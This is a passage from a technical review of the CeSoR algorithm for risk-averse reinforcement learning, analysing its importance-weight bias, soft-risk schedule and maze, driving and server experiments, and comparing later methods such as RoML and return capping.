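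(3.2 + 64 × 0.2) / (16 + 64 × 0.2) = 16 / 28.8 ≈ 0.56

At 0.56, the sampler produces both situations again, and the next update brings the probability back to 0.2, apart from sampling noise.

The policy update is still biased as long as the guard probability is 1. In a batch of 400, the episodes without a guard should have a total weight of 320, but they have only 64, because only 64 of the reference episodes have no guard and each has a weight of 1. The episodes with a guard have the correct total of 80, with 16 from the reference episodes and 320 × 0.2 = 64 from the sampled ones. Episodes with a guard therefore make up 80/144, or 56%, of the total weight instead of 20%.

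This bias comes from computing the weights separately for the two parts of the batch. The usual remedy is to treat the batch as one sample from a mixture and give every episode the weight

w = f(C; φ0) / ( ν f(C; φ0) + (1−ν) f(C; φ) )

No weight can then exceed 1/ν, which is 5 in this example, and coverage is complete for any φ. When the sampler is at (1, 32), each of the 64 episodes without a guard gets the weight 5, giving the correct total of 320. Each of the 336 episodes with a guard gets 0.2/0.84 ≈ 0.24, giving the correct total of 80.

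Another option is to cap the guard probability just below 1. The released package contains only the general procedure, and its description doesn't prescribe a cap. One would naturally go in the small class that the user writes to define the family of distributions. A cap of 0.99 would restore coverage in theory but help little in a single batch. About three of the 320 sampled episodes would have no guard, each with a weight of 0.8/0.01 = 80, so the update would depend heavily on whether the batch happened to contain two or five of them.

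Reference episodes use a fifth of the batch on ordinary conditions, most of which teach a risk-averse agent little. But they give the trainer two quantiles that need no correction and a continuous record of how the agent performs under the real distribution of contexts.

### Soft risk

The sampler alone doesn't solve blindness to success, because sampling more episodes with a guard doesn't help an agent whose lowest returns are all equal. Soft risk addresses this by including episodes with higher returns in the update.

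With α = 5%, M = 250 steps and a schedule share κ of 80%, the formula in step 6 becomes α′ = 1 − 0.95m/200 for the first 200 steps:

| Step | Soft risk level α′ | Episodes that count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | practically all |
| 50 | 76% | the worst three quarters |
| 100 | 52.5% | roughly the worse half |
| 150 | 29% | the worst 29% |
| 200 to 250 | 5% | the worst 5% |

Greenberg and colleagues argue that when the risk level α′ is close to 1, no tail barrier can be wider than α′. The update then includes returns above the barrier, so the gradient isn't zero. An agent that reaches the target in 10% of episodes can therefore learn from those episodes.

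This protection fades as α′ falls. An agent that still failed identically in 90% of its episodes would stop learning after step 21, when α′ drops below 90%. To keep learning, the agent must fail this way in fewer than 52.5% of episodes by step 100, and in fewer than 5% by step 200. If 8% of episodes still run out of time at that point and no episode does worse, the gradient vanishes just as it does in GCVaR. Soft risk therefore works only if the agent learns to succeed faster than the schedule lowers α′. Greenberg and colleagues call their schedule a heuristic and leave to future work an adaptive one that would maximise the probability of avoiding blindness. Designing it would need sharper probability bounds than theirs.

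Soft risk also conflicts with the aim of training, because a risk level near 1 favours the short path past the guard. Without the cross-entropy sampler, soft risk fails in the maze for the same reason a warm start does.

### Does the sampler keep the agent cautious?

Greenberg and colleagues say their sampler preserves risk aversion despite the soft risk level. The sampler supplies difficult conditions, and the optimiser learns from the strategies that succeed under them. An agent that meets a guard in most episodes should learn early that the long path is better, even while α′ is close to 1.

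The importance weights complicate this explanation, because their purpose is to cancel the effect of the changed sampling. Write h(C) for the average contribution to the gradient from episodes in context C. If the sampler covers every context and the weights are exact, the average weighted contribution is

∫ f(C; φ) · [f(C; φ0) / f(C; φ)] · h(C) dC = ∫ f(C; φ0) · h(C) dC

The average gradient does not depend on the sampler's parameters φ, so a better sampler makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average direction. This treats q′ as fixed, which is reasonable because it comes from the reference episodes. With α′ near 1, that direction leads towards the highest mean return under real conditions, and so to the short path. Although the agent sees far more guards, each one has less weight in the gradient. If the sampler keeps the agent cautious at this stage, the average effect must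 come from inexact weights.

One source of inexact weights is the lost coverage described above. Another is clipping. Greenberg and colleagues limit every weight to the range from 1/5 to 5, so that no single episode can dominate the update. At φ = (1, 76), an episode with a payment of 150 has the exact weight

w = (0.2/1) × [(1/32)e^(−150/32)] / [(1/76)e^(−150/76)] ≈ 0.03

Clipping raises this to 0.2, more than six times the correct value. The lower limit applies to every episode with a payment above 48, which is just over half of those sampled.

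The upper limit shifts the weighting in the same direction. If the guard probability is 0.99, an episode without a guard should have a weight of about 80 but is clipped to 5. In general, a sampler that makes dangerous contexts more common gives them weights below 1 and safe contexts weights above 1, so clipping at both ends gives dangerous contexts too much weight and safe ones too little.

How much this changes the agent's incentives in the maze is a matter of arithmetic. Take α′ = 1 and 20% reference episodes, and calculate what crossing the guarded zone seems to cost on average under three kinds of weights:

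| Weights | Apparent share of episodes with a guard | Apparent cost of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with full coverage | 20% | 6.4 |
| Unclipped, but the sampler always produces a guard | 56% | 18 |
| Clipped to 1/5 and 5, at φ = (1, 76) | 61% | 35 |

The agent loses at most 32 points for steps, so a shorter path always saves less than 32 points. If the short path carries an apparent loss of 35 points, the long path is better even for an agent trained only to maximize its mean return. At 6.4 points the short path is better, and at 18 the better choice depends on the exact lengths of the two paths.

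This supports the claim that the sampler preserves risk aversion, but suggests a different explanation. The agent may stay cautious because the weights only partly correct for the dangerous conditions. This explanation is inferred from the published formulas and applies to a simplified maze, and the experiments do not establish it. Repeating the training with the mixture weights given above, which are exact and never exceed 5, would test it directly. If the agent still learned the long path, clipping and lost coverage could not be the reason.

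Greenberg and colleagues mention a result that helps explain this effect. Maximising CVaR is equivalent to a robust optimisation problem in which the agent maximises its mean return while an opponent makes bad outcomes more probable, by a factor of up to 1/α. Training on the mean under conditions that are too harsh is a crude version of this problem. It is crude because the harshness that clipping produces depends on the sampler's current distribution and the clipping limits of 1/5 and 5, whereas the opponent's limit is known.

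The bias also doesn't end when α′ reaches α. If the agent still crossed the guarded zone then, the mean payment in the worst 5% of its crossings would be 76. With clipped weights at φ = (1, 76), the payments in the policy update average about 116, so the agent trains against a harsher standard than the CVaR at 5% that the trainer asked for. This does no harm in the maze, because the long path is the right choice under either standard. In a task where extra caution reduces the average return, the bias could make the agent more cautious than intended.

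The published algorithm also uses the same weights to update φ, so clipping affects the sampler. At φ = (1, 76), nearly all sampled elite episodes have an exact weight below 0.2, and clipping makes their weights equal. The update then resembles the unweighted version that searches for an optimum, which does nothing to keep the distribution close to the real one. The mean payment would rise to 116 in the next round and 152 in the one after, instead of staying at 76. The reference episodes, which have a weight of 1, would eventually stop the increase at about 340, more than ten times the real mean.

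The sampler would get that far only if the agent kept crossing the guarded zone for dozens of batches. If the agent learns to stay away, its returns no longer depend on the payments, and the mean payment falls again. In a task where the agent can't avoid the danger, such as driving behind another car, that dependence remains, and the trainer would need to watch how far φ has moved from φ0.

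## What did the training experiments show?

Greenberg and colleagues presented the CeSoR algorithm at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. They tested the sampler on its own and then trained agents on three simulated tasks: the Guarded Maze, a driving game and server allocation. They report better risk aversion in all three.

### The sampler without an agent

The simplest test involved no learning. The original distribution was uniform between 0 and 1, each number served as its own score, and the sampler had to concentrate on the lowest tenth, which has a mean of 0.05. The sampler used Beta distributions, starting with the uniform one, and its sample mean fell from 0.5 to 0.05 within two iterations.

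That is about the speed one would expect with an elite fraction of 20%. The first elite consists of the numbers below 0.2, and a distribution fitted to them has a mean of about 0.1. More than a fifth of the next batch lies below 0.1, so the algorithm can use the true threshold. The next fit has a mean of about 0.05.

A correct mean doesn't guarantee a correct distribution, because every Beta distribution sometimes produces numbers above 0.1, which the ideal sampler would never do. The scores also stay fixed in this test, so it can't show whether the sampler keeps up with an agent that is learning.

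### Five agents in the Guarded Maze

In the maze, Greenberg and colleagues compared CeSoR with an ordinary policy gradient that maximises the mean return, GCVaR, and two reduced versions of CeSoR. CeR omits soft risk, and SoR omits the cross-entropy sampler.

| Agent | Sampler | Soft risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | no | no | Takes the short path past the guard |
| GCVaR | no | no | Avoids the guard but doesn't reach the target |
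| CeR | yes | no | Doesn't learn the long path |
| SoR | no | yes | Doesn't learn the long path |
| CeSoR | yes | yes | Takes the long path |

The risk-neutral agent learned the behavior its objective rewards. CeR encountered more guards but had the same blindness to success as GCVaR. SoR learned the short path first, so it failed in the same way as the warm start described earlier.

A later paper, *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025), used a version of the same maze and reports a 5% quantile of −3.7 for the best cautious policy. That corresponds to a walk of roughly 20 steps, about twice the length of the short path. By comparison, an agent that never reaches the goal gets −32 in the original maze, and one that takes the short path averages about −70 in its worst 5% of episodes. The long path takes about ten more steps but saves 6.4 points in expected payments to the guard,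 so caution reduces the average return by only three or four points.

In this maze, the combination works where neither part does alone, but the comparison doesn't show why the sampler helps. The previous section suggested that clipped weights may keep the agent cautious by making the guard seem more common than it is. SoR doesn't have this bias because it draws all its episodes from the real distribution, so all its weights are 1. CeSoR differs from SoR in both how many dangerous episodes it sees and how much its weights exaggerate their frequency, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

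### Why the sampler returned to the real distribution

Once the CeSoR agent had learned the long path, the sampler's parameters drifted back towards φ0, as expected, since guards no longer affected the agent's return. About 20% of the worst episodes then have a guard, the same share as in the rest, so fitting the sampler to the worst episodes brings the guard probability back to its original value.

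The drift can also reverse. If a later update led the agent back towards the guard, crossings with large penalties would reappear among the worst episodes, and the sampler would make guards more common again.

When φ drifts back to φ0, it means only that the context no longer affects which episodes are worst. It doesn't show that the agent has become safe. An agent that wanders until time runs out would produce the same drift, because a guard it never meets doesn't affect its return. The trainer has to look at the returns to distinguish this agent from a safe one.

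### Comparison with distributional reinforcement learning

In an appendix, Greenberg and colleagues compared CeSoR with distributional reinforcement learning, which ended at −32 in the maze. This result is harder to interpret than the failure of GCVaR, because CeSoR and the distributional method may have optimised different objectives. Mead and colleagues explain that most distributional methods optimise a "dynamic" CVaR, which applies the risk measure again at every step, while CeSoR and GCVaR optimise the "static" CVaR, which applies it only to the return of the whole episode. A policy that is good by the dynamic measure can be too cautious or too bold by the static one. The comparison shows that learning the full distribution of returns is not enough to solve this maze, but it is weaker evidence about how well such methods can optimise the static measure.

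### Following an unpredictable driver

In the Driving Game, the agent has to stay close behind another car without colliding. The leading car takes 20 random actions per episode. Each time, it may keep going, accelerate, slow down, change lane or brake as hard as it can, with a probability of only 0.002 for the hard braking. The context is the sequence of the leading car's actions, and the sampler adjusts the probabilities of the five actions.

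At least one emergency stop occurs in 1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 3.9% of episodes, or about 16 episodes in a batch of 400. At the target level of α = 1%, only three episodes in such a batch determine a GCVaR update.

CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost, which is the CVaR of the return with its sign reversed, by 28% compared with the baseline. The agent also kept a larger, safer distance from the leader. We would expect this from an agent trained on many emergency stops, so it makes the result easier to believe than the percentage alone.

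The percentage depends on how the designers scored the game. If a penalty of 100 falls to 72, the reduction is 28%. If every episode carried an extra fixed penalty of 100, the agent should still drive the same way, but the same improvement would be a fall from 200 to 172, or 14%. The figure also can't be read as a 28% reduction in collisions, because the penalty includes other errors, such as falling too far behind.

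Suppose each of the worst 1% of episodes contains exactly one emergency stop. One in 20 actions in these episodes is then an emergency stop, so a sampler that matches this rate raises the braking probability from 0.2% to 5%. About 64% of the sampled episodes would then contain at least one stop. With 80 reference episodes and 320 sampled ones, a batch would include about 32 episodes from the worst 1% instead of four.

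Those 32 are worth less than they seem because their weights differ. A sampled episode with one stop has a weight of

(0.002/0.05) × (0.998/0.95)¹⁹ ≈ 0.10

while a reference episode has a weight of 1. The effective sample size for the worst 1% is therefore about 14, still three and a half times what the real distribution gives. With CeSoR's clipping, each weight of 0.10 becomes 0.20, and the effective sample size rises to about 24. But clipping has added no information. It has made the weights more equal by giving the worst episodes a total weight of about 7 instead of 4, so a larger effective sample size can be a sign of bias.

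The sampler also treats the leader's 20 actions as independent draws from one distribution. It can learn to sample emergency braking more often, but not specifically after the leader has accelerated, when braking is especially dangerous. In this game, frequent braking produces the dangerous combinations often enough to be useful. If accidents in another task required a particular sequence of events, the sampler would have to model that sequence, which takes many more parameters.

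### Preparing for a peak in demand

In the third task, the agent decides how many servers to run. Servers cost money, but running too few keeps users waiting. Demand is usually ordinary, but it peaks suddenly in about one of every 72 episodes.

The three agents settled on different numbers of servers for ordinary demand:

| Agent | Default number of servers |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4 |
| GCVaR | 8 |
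| CeSoR | 5 |

GCVaR stays ready for a peak at all times. It runs three more servers than CeSoR, and since a peak occurs about once in 72 episodes, that adds up to 216 extra server-episodes for each peak. CeSoR runs one more server than the risk-neutral agent. An agent that runs fewer servers by default can still be prepared for a peak, because it can add more when demand rises, but it has to learn how quickly to react. A batch of 400 episodes from the real distribution contains only five or six peaks, so GCVaR has few chances to learn this.

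The sampler worked less well here than in the other tasks. It used a binomial distribution, which gives the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials, and this fitted the worst episodes poorly. For example, if every bad episode contains exactly one peak, which could start at any of many moments, the best-fitting binomial distribution has a mean of one. But only about 37% of the episodes it produces contain exactly one peak. About 37% contain none, and about 26% contain two or more.

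CeSoR also proved sensitive to the elite fraction. It failed on this task with ρ = 0.3, although the usual value is 0.2. That seems a small change, but a simplified calculation suggests how it could matter. Assume that an episode has either one peak or none, that every episode with a peak has a lower return than every episode without one, and that the batches are large enough to ignore noise. Using CeSoR's reference episodes and clipped weights, the share of sampled episodes with a peak develops as follows:

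| Update | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 11% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 14% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 56% | 5.0% |

At ρ = 0.3, the elite is so large that most of its episodes are ordinary. The sampler makes peaks more common, but the importance weights correct for this increase when the sampler fits its next distribution. The threshold hardly moves, and the share of peaks stops rising at 5%. The estimation algorithm stalls in the same way when its elite fraction is too large.

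The usual setting, ρ = 0.2, is also close to the limit. With exact weights, the share would stop rising at about 10%. It keeps rising in the table because clipping gives the peaks too much weight. This calculation is for an idealised task, and the actual experiment may have failed for other reasons. But it suggests that a trainer who faces rarer events should try a smaller elite fraction and check that the sampler has moved towards those events.

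### Small tasks with known risks

The policies in these experiments were linear functions or small neural networks, and Greenberg and colleagues built the simulators themselves. That is reasonable for a first test, and the maze isolates the failure it was meant to expose. But designing a task to demonstrate a problem also means choosing its rewards, its rare events and the family of distributions that describes them. The results show that CeSoR can solve the problem, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it will help in tasks that weren't designed for it.

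In all three tasks, the trainer also knew the real distribution of contexts exactly. A company that trains a driving agent has to estimate it. If the true probability of emergency braking were 0.002 per action, the company would need to observe about 50,000 actions, or 2,500 episodes of the Driving Game, to estimate it to within 10%. If its estimate were twice the true value, the importance weight for every episode with one emergency stop would be about double the correct value. Running more simulated episodes would not correct this, because the simulator would contain the same error.

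The paper's error bars show variation between test episodes. They indicate how precisely the tests measured a given agent, but not how much the result would vary if training were repeated with different random seeds.

That second kind of variation can be large. Mead and colleagues trained a stronger CVaR method on their version of the maze, using PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. Of six runs that differed only in their random seed, two found the long path, one settled on the short path and three never learned to reach the target. Someone who ran the method only once could have concluded that it was cautious, reckless or useless. CeSoR may well be more consistent, but testing a finished agent can't establish that, however many episodes the test includes.

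### What other groups have repeated

Other groups have confirmed the failure that CeSoR was meant to fix. Mead and colleagues ran the standard CVaR policy gradient (GCVaR) on their maze, and none of its six runs reached the target. At the 95% confidence level, that is compatible with a success rate of up to 39%, so this result alone doesn't show that the method always fails. Their runs also had only 66 updates, compared with the original 250. More updates would probably not have helped, since GCVaR stopped learning by about the 30th batch in the original experiment.

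The failures in the related mazes described earlier suggest the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues also tracked the size of the gradient in their maze and attribute the failure there to the gradient vanishing. Yudong Luo led both that study and the one by Luo and Delage, so the two are not independent, but neither involved anyone from the CeSoR paper.

There appears to be no independent rerun of CeSoR, so the evidence for the algorithm still comes from the people who designed it. Luo and Delage left it out of their comparison because it requires control over the randomness of the environment. Mead and colleagues mention the same requirement and leave combining CeSoR with their own method to future work. The Guarded Maze, however, has become a small benchmark. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses another modified version of it to compare planning algorithms, which search through possible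 actions instead of training a policy.

Mead and colleagues also raise two objections that affect how much the original maze result proves. One concerns the baseline, GCVaR, which scores every action by the return of the whole episode and doesn't compare that return with what the agent could normally expect from its current state. Both features make it hard to work out which actions were good, so GCVaR's poor performance is unsurprising. CeSoR uses GCVaR as its own optimiser, so GCVaR is the right comparison for measuring what the sampler and soft risk add. But beating it is only weak evidence that CeSoR is better than CVaR training in general.

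Mead and colleagues also object to the scoring. In the original maze, only the first 32 steps reduce the agent's score, so wandering until time runs out has a better CVaR than taking the short path. An agent trained on CVaR is therefore less likely to settle on the short path. When Mead and colleagues penalized every step, never arriving brought a far larger penalty, and the short path became the second-best option.

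The change matters for soft risk, which starts by rewarding the short path. In the original maze, lowering the risk level gives an agent that has learned this path a reason to leave it, because even aimless wandering is better in the worst 5% of episodes. With a penalty for every step, wandering is worse, and the agent could stay on the short path unless it had already learned the long one. Mead and colleagues warn that lowering the risk level gradually can trap an agent this way. CeSoR's sampler might prevent this by making guards common early in training, but neither group has tested CeSoR in the harder maze.

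## Which later methods extend or replace the sampler?

CeSoR needs a trainer who can set the conditions of an episode, knows how often each one occurs in reality, and can describe them with a manageable family of distributions. One later algorithm has the same requirements and uses the same kind of sampler for a different problem. Most other methods don't use the sampler, because in many environments the trainer doesn't have that much control.

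### From bad episodes to hard tasks

Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, apply the sampler to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to adapt to tasks it hasn't met before. A task might be a robot body of a certain weight or a certain type of road. It stays the same for several episodes, and the agent has to infer it from what happens. The algorithm is called RoML (Robust Meta RL), and its objective is

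CVaR_α( E[ R | task ] )

This objective averages the return within each task, then takes the mean over the worst α share of tasks. It therefore includes good episodes at full weight if they come from a hard task, and a bad episode on an easy task has little effect.

CVaR over tasks can be much higher than CVaR over episodes. Suppose a driving agent works in many equally difficult towns, and in each one 99% of trips return 100 points and 1% end in a crash that returns −1,000. The average in every town is 89, so the CVaR over towns is also 89 at any risk level. The CVaR over trips at 5% is (1 × −1,000 + 4 × 100)/5 = −120. At the same risk level, CVaR over tasks is never lower than CVaR over episodes, because averaging within a task offsets its worst episodes with better ones. A good result for RoML therefore does not show that single episodes are safe.

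RoML samples tasks much as CeSoR samples contexts, and it refits the sampler to the hardest tasks after every batch. It estimates the α-quantile from the whole batch, with importance weights, whereas CeSoR uses only the reference episodes.

RoML updates the agent with an ordinary meta-learning step on all the tasks in the batch. Unlike CeSoR, it uses no importance weights in this update. This is correct if the sampler produces exactly the worst α share of tasks, because the plain average over those tasks is the CVaR. Otherwise the agent trains for whatever mixture of tasks the sampler produces.

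In one experiment, each task is a target speed drawn uniformly from 0 to 7, and the sampler uses Beta distributions with one adjustable parameter. If the fastest 5% of speeds are the hardest, the best-fitting of these distributions puts only about 52% of its tasks in that range. A fifth of the batch comes from the original uniform distribution, so about 43% of all training tasks belong to the hardest 5%. The agent therefore trains on an objective that is milder than CVaR at 5% but far harsher than the mean.

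In the maze, clipped weights may have kept the CeSoR agent cautious by exaggerating how often it would meet a guard. RoML exaggerates the frequency of hard tasks by design.

### Why RoML can use a critic

The standard CVaR policy gradient is biased unless the baseline (the amount subtracted from the returns) is the α-quantile. Most modern algorithms reduce noise by subtracting a critic, a learned estimate of the expected return from the current state, but this restriction rules that out. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the restriction disappears when the CVaR is over tasks.

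Write V_z(θ) for the agent's average return on task z and D(z) for the density of the tasks. Then

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ D(z) V_z(θ) dz, over the worst α share of tasks

A change in θ alters the value of each task, and it also alters which tasks belong to the worst share. The tasks that enter or leave are at the boundary, where the value equals the quantile. The policy has no influence on D(z), and the worst share always has the total probability α, so the tasks that enter are exactly as probable as the tasks that leave. Their contributions cancel, which leaves

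∂CVaR/∂θ = (1/α) ∫ D(z) (∂V_z/∂θ) dz

This is an average of ordinary policy gradients, one for each hard task. Each gradient covers all episodes of its task, good and bad, so subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy changes the probability of the low-return episodes, so the gradient needs the quantile to correct for that.

Selecting by task helps against blindness to success, because the agent also learns from episodes in which it handles dangerous conditions well.

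The proof assumes that returns and task values vary continuously, and that the trainer knows which tasks are the worst. In the experiments, the agent attempted each task only once, so a single return served as the estimate of the task's value. Some of the tasks selected as the worst were therefore easy ones on which the agent had been unlucky. This matters most for CVaR-ML, a simpler method with no sampler that discards all but the worst tasks in each batch. Selecting those tasks by a single return reintroduces the bias that the theorem rules out. RoML keeps every sampled task in the policy update, so luck affects only the fit of its sampler.

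### RoML on simulated robots

The first test was a navigation problem similar to the Guarded Maze, with a risk level of 1%. A short path leads over a bridge that becomes slippery in the rain, and a longer path avoids it. Each task is a different intensity of rain, which the agent doesn't observe. VariBAD, a standard meta-learning algorithm, took the bridge and occasionally fell. RoML and CVaR-ML both learned to take the longer path, but RoML learned much faster. Once the agent avoided the bridge, RoML's sampler returned to the real distribution of rain, as CeSoR's sampler did in the maze.

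Greenberg and colleagues then trained simulated robots in 12 environments with a risk level of 5%, repeating every experiment with 30 random seeds. They added RoML to VariBAD in all 12 and to PEARL, another meta-learning algorithm, in six. They also ran CeSoR and PAIRED, a method that learns to generate training environments. The table gives the CVaR over 1,000 test tasks for a two-legged running robot, the HalfCheetah:

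| What varies between tasks | CVaR-ML | PAIRED | CeSoR | VariBAD | RoML with VariBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | −897 | −725 | −2,606 | −202 | −184 |
| Body mass | 38 | 438 | 902 | 1,072 | 1,259 |
| Mass, head size and damping | 76 | 218 | 478 | 835 | 935 |
| Ten properties, first set | 120 | 229 | 637 | 1,126 | 1,227 |
| Ten properties, second set | 141 | 354 | 981 | 1,536 | 1,697 |
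| Ten properties, third set | 81 | 81 | 664 | 988 | 999 |

RoML had a higher CVaR than the algorithm it was built on in all 18 comparisons. The gains ranged from 17%, with varying body mass, to almost nothing in one comparison with PEARL, where the CVaR rose from 1,140 to 1,141 and the standard deviation between seeds was more than 30. The average return fell in 13 of the 18 comparisons, sometimes by more than the CVaR rose. With PEARL and varying body mass, for example, the CVaR rose by 71 points and the average fell by 173.

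CeSoR did worse than even the risk-neutral VariBAD in all six environments. This is weak evidence about the samplers, which are nearly identical in CeSoR and RoML. CeSoR isn't a meta-learning method and ran on a different underlying algorithm here, so the gap probably comes more from the learner than from the choice of tasks.

A better test of the sampler is to replace it and leave the rest unchanged. Greenberg and colleagues tried a naive version that runs 100 tasks at the start, records the five with the lowest returns, and draws only from those five afterwards. It was clearly worse than RoML in three of four environments and slightly worse in the fourth. In three of the four, it was also worse than VariBAD with no sampler. An untrained agent fails at nearly everything, so its five worst tasks may not be the ones that are hard for a trained agent. The naive version also can't generalise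 from those five tasks to similar ones. The experiment shows that a sampler needs to adjust to what is hard for the agent as it trains, generalise to similar tasks, or both, but it doesn't show which. It also doesn't rule out using a list of hard tasks that the trainer updates during training.

RoML's fitted parameters also show which properties make a task hard. In a small test outside reinforcement learning, a model had to fit sine curves from ten points each. The sampler quickly moved to curves with high amplitudes, raised the frequencies slightly, and did not change the phase.

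RoML requires the trainer to have the same control as CeSoR does, but it discards no episodes and works with any meta-learning algorithm. It should do better than CeSoR where conditions last long enough for the agent to adapt to them. Where the danger comes from a single unlucky episode, RoML's objective masks it by averaging that episode with others.

### Capping good returns

The return-capping method of Mead and colleagues requires no control over the environment. It keeps all episodes rather than discarding the good ones, and replaces each return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap. The agent maximises the average capped return, which it can improve only by raising returns that are below the cap.

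The two invented policies from earlier both have an average return of 10. Policy A usually returns 20 but loses 100 in 4% of episodes and 500 in 1%. Policy B returns 9 or 11. Capping returns at 9 lowers policy B's average to 9 and policy A's to 0.95 × 9 − 4 − 5 = −0.45.

The cap of 9 is the 5% quantile of the better policy, and this choice always works. Write q_x for the x-quantile of a policy's returns. The average capped return is the average of min(q_x, C) over all x from 0 to 1. Below α, min(q_x, C) is at most q_x, and above α it is at most C. Therefore

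E[min(R, C)] ≤ α · CVaR_α + (1−α) · C

If C is the α-quantile of returns for the policy with the best CVaR, that policy's average capped return equals its upper limit. Every policy with a lower CVaR has a lower limit, so its average capped return is also lower.

The method also spreads the capped return over the steps of an episode. The reward at each step is the change in min(running total, C), where C is the cap. Gains above the cap add no reward, but if the total falls from above the cap to below it, the agent receives a negative reward equal to the shortfall below the cap. Because every step has a reward, the trainer can use a critic and an algorithm such as PPO. The agent has to observe its running total, because the best cautious action can depend on how much reward it has already collected.

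Nobody knows the best policy's quantile in advance, so Mead and colleagues estimate it from the current policy and smooth the estimate over time. On its own, this estimate would bring back the tail barrier. In their harder maze, which subtracts a point for every step, an episode in which the agent never reaches the goal returns about −161. If 90% of episodes end this way, the 5% quantile is also about −161. Returns are capped at that quantile, so they all count as −161 and the gradient is zero.

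A minimum cap prevents this. Any policy's CVaR is a safe minimum, since it can't exceed the best policy's quantile. To keep the gradient from vanishing, the minimum has to be slightly higher than the return for doing nothing, and in this maze it was −151. Reaching the target then scores 10 points more than failing, so the agent learns to reach it. At first, the choice of path makes little difference to the capped return. If the short path is about ten steps long, an episode on it falls below −151 only when the guard's penalty exceeds about 157 points, which happens in 0.15% of crossings. As the agent improves, the cap rises, and the penalty begins to affect which path the agent learns to take.

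All six return-capping runs found the long path, compared with two of six for the CVaR version of PPO. Although the cap of −3.7 is theoretically correct, it worked worst in this maze when used as the minimum cap from the start. According to Mead and colleagues, a high cap makes the shorter path attractive early on, so the agent stops exploring before it finds the long one.

The results in other tasks were more mixed. In a betting game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything every time has the highest average return but ends in ruin in 74% of games. The standard CVaR gradient learned to bet nothing, whereas return capping learned a policy that did clearly better than betting nothing, even in its worst fifth of games. In a road-navigation task, two of the eight runs with the CVaR version of PPO never learned to reach the destination,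 but return capping did only about as well as the other six.

In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land safely. Mead and colleagues added a random bonus for landing on the right, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. In the worst fifth of cases, the bonus averages −70, so a cautious agent should land on the left. Agents trained with return capping learned to do so reliably only with a minimum cap taken from a trained risk-neutral agent. Training that risk-neutral agent took 400,000 steps, on top of the 1.5 million for the main training.

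### Adding quantiles to the objective

Luo and Delage recover the wasted episodes in a different way. CVaR is the average of all quantiles up to α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ q_β dβ, with β from 0 to α

One later method optimises a weighted sum of CVaR and an equal expression written in terms of the return's quantiles. Because the two have the same value, the objective doesn't change, but the gradient estimates do. The CVaR gradient uses only the worst episodes. The return's quantiles can be calculated step by step from the quantiles of later rewards, much like an ordinary value function, so every step of every episode provides information.

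In their maze, this combination quickly settled on the cautious path. In a version of Lunar Lander where the noisy bonus had a mean of zero, it was also the only method that landed the spacecraft on the safe side nearly every time. There is no proof that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting policy. Luo and Delage point out that the weight on this part can fall to zero during training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient with its known properties, including that learning tends to stop at a tail barrier.

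They also tested return capping, which earned high returns but didn't find the cautious path in every run. They gave it the quantile of the best cautious policy, which was known for this maze. This setting did worst in Mead and colleagues' mazes, so the comparison may underrate return capping. A third method, Predictive CVaR-PG, multiplies each reward by the predicted probability that the episode will end among the worst. It failed in both the maze and Lunar Lander, possibly because the prediction is hard to learn.

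Return capping and quantile gradients make better use of the episodes that occur, but they can't produce rare conditions. Luo and Delage used batches of 20 episodes. In the server task from the CeSoR experiments, demand peaks in about one of 72 episodes, so about three quarters of such batches would contain no peak. A cross-entropy sampler should work better there, while the other methods should work better where the trainer can't set the conditions, or where bad episodes come mainly from the agent's own choices, which the sampler can't influence.

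### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

The mixture policies of Luo and colleagues start from the observation that caution often matters in only a few places. A driver on an empty highway can drive as a risk-neutral driver would. They therefore combine two policies:

π(a|s) = w(s) · π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) · πⁿ(a|s)

The agent's policy mixes a risk-neutral policy πⁿ with an adjustable policy π′, which it uses in state s with probability w(s). The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w, and still uses only the worst episodes of each batch. πⁿ is trained on all stored past episodes with an algorithm designed for recorded data.

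The risk-neutral part also removes the tail barrier because it takes the agent to the goal early in training, so the worst episodes no longer all end with the same return. In the maze, a trained agent used π′ mostly around the starting point, where it had to turn towards the longer path. After that turn, both policies chose the same actions.

Starting with an already trained risk-neutral policy worked in the small maze but not in Lunar Lander, where the resulting agent was less cautious than when both parts learned together. Luo and colleagues suggest that such a policy has had too little training on states near the cautious route. The method also depends on the two policies favoring the same actions in most states. When Mead and colleagues added a 70-point bonus for landing on the risky side, the two policies favored opposite directions, and the mixture became risk-neutral.

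Luo and colleagues compared their mixture policy with CeSoR in the Driving Game, using CeSoR's published code, a risk level of 5% and batches of 80 episodes. Each batch contains about three emergency stops. CeSoR learned fastest and had the best tail returns. The mixture policy was slightly behind, and the standard CVaR gradient was worst. Adding CeSoR's sampler and soft risk to the mixture policy raised its performance to about CeSoR's level but no higher, while adding soft risk alone only sped up its early learning.

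This independent test of CeSoR supports the original result, but it covers only one task, which CeSoR's designers had built. It also suggests that control over the environment adds little here. CeSoR could make the leading car brake more often and the mixture policy could not, yet their results differed only slightly. The risk level may explain this. At 5%, the worst episodes also include many with more ordinary mistakes, while at the original 1% emergency stops matter more. I expect the sampler's advantage to grow as the danger gets rarer, but nobody has run that comparison.

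### Letting an opponent choose the conditions

A learned adversary avoids the limits that a Beta or exponential distribution puts on the conditions a sampler can produce. It is a second agent, usually a neural network, that changes the environment during training and gets more reward when the first agent does badly. In the Driving Game, an adversary could learn to brake right after accelerating, a sequence that CeSoR's sampler can't single out.

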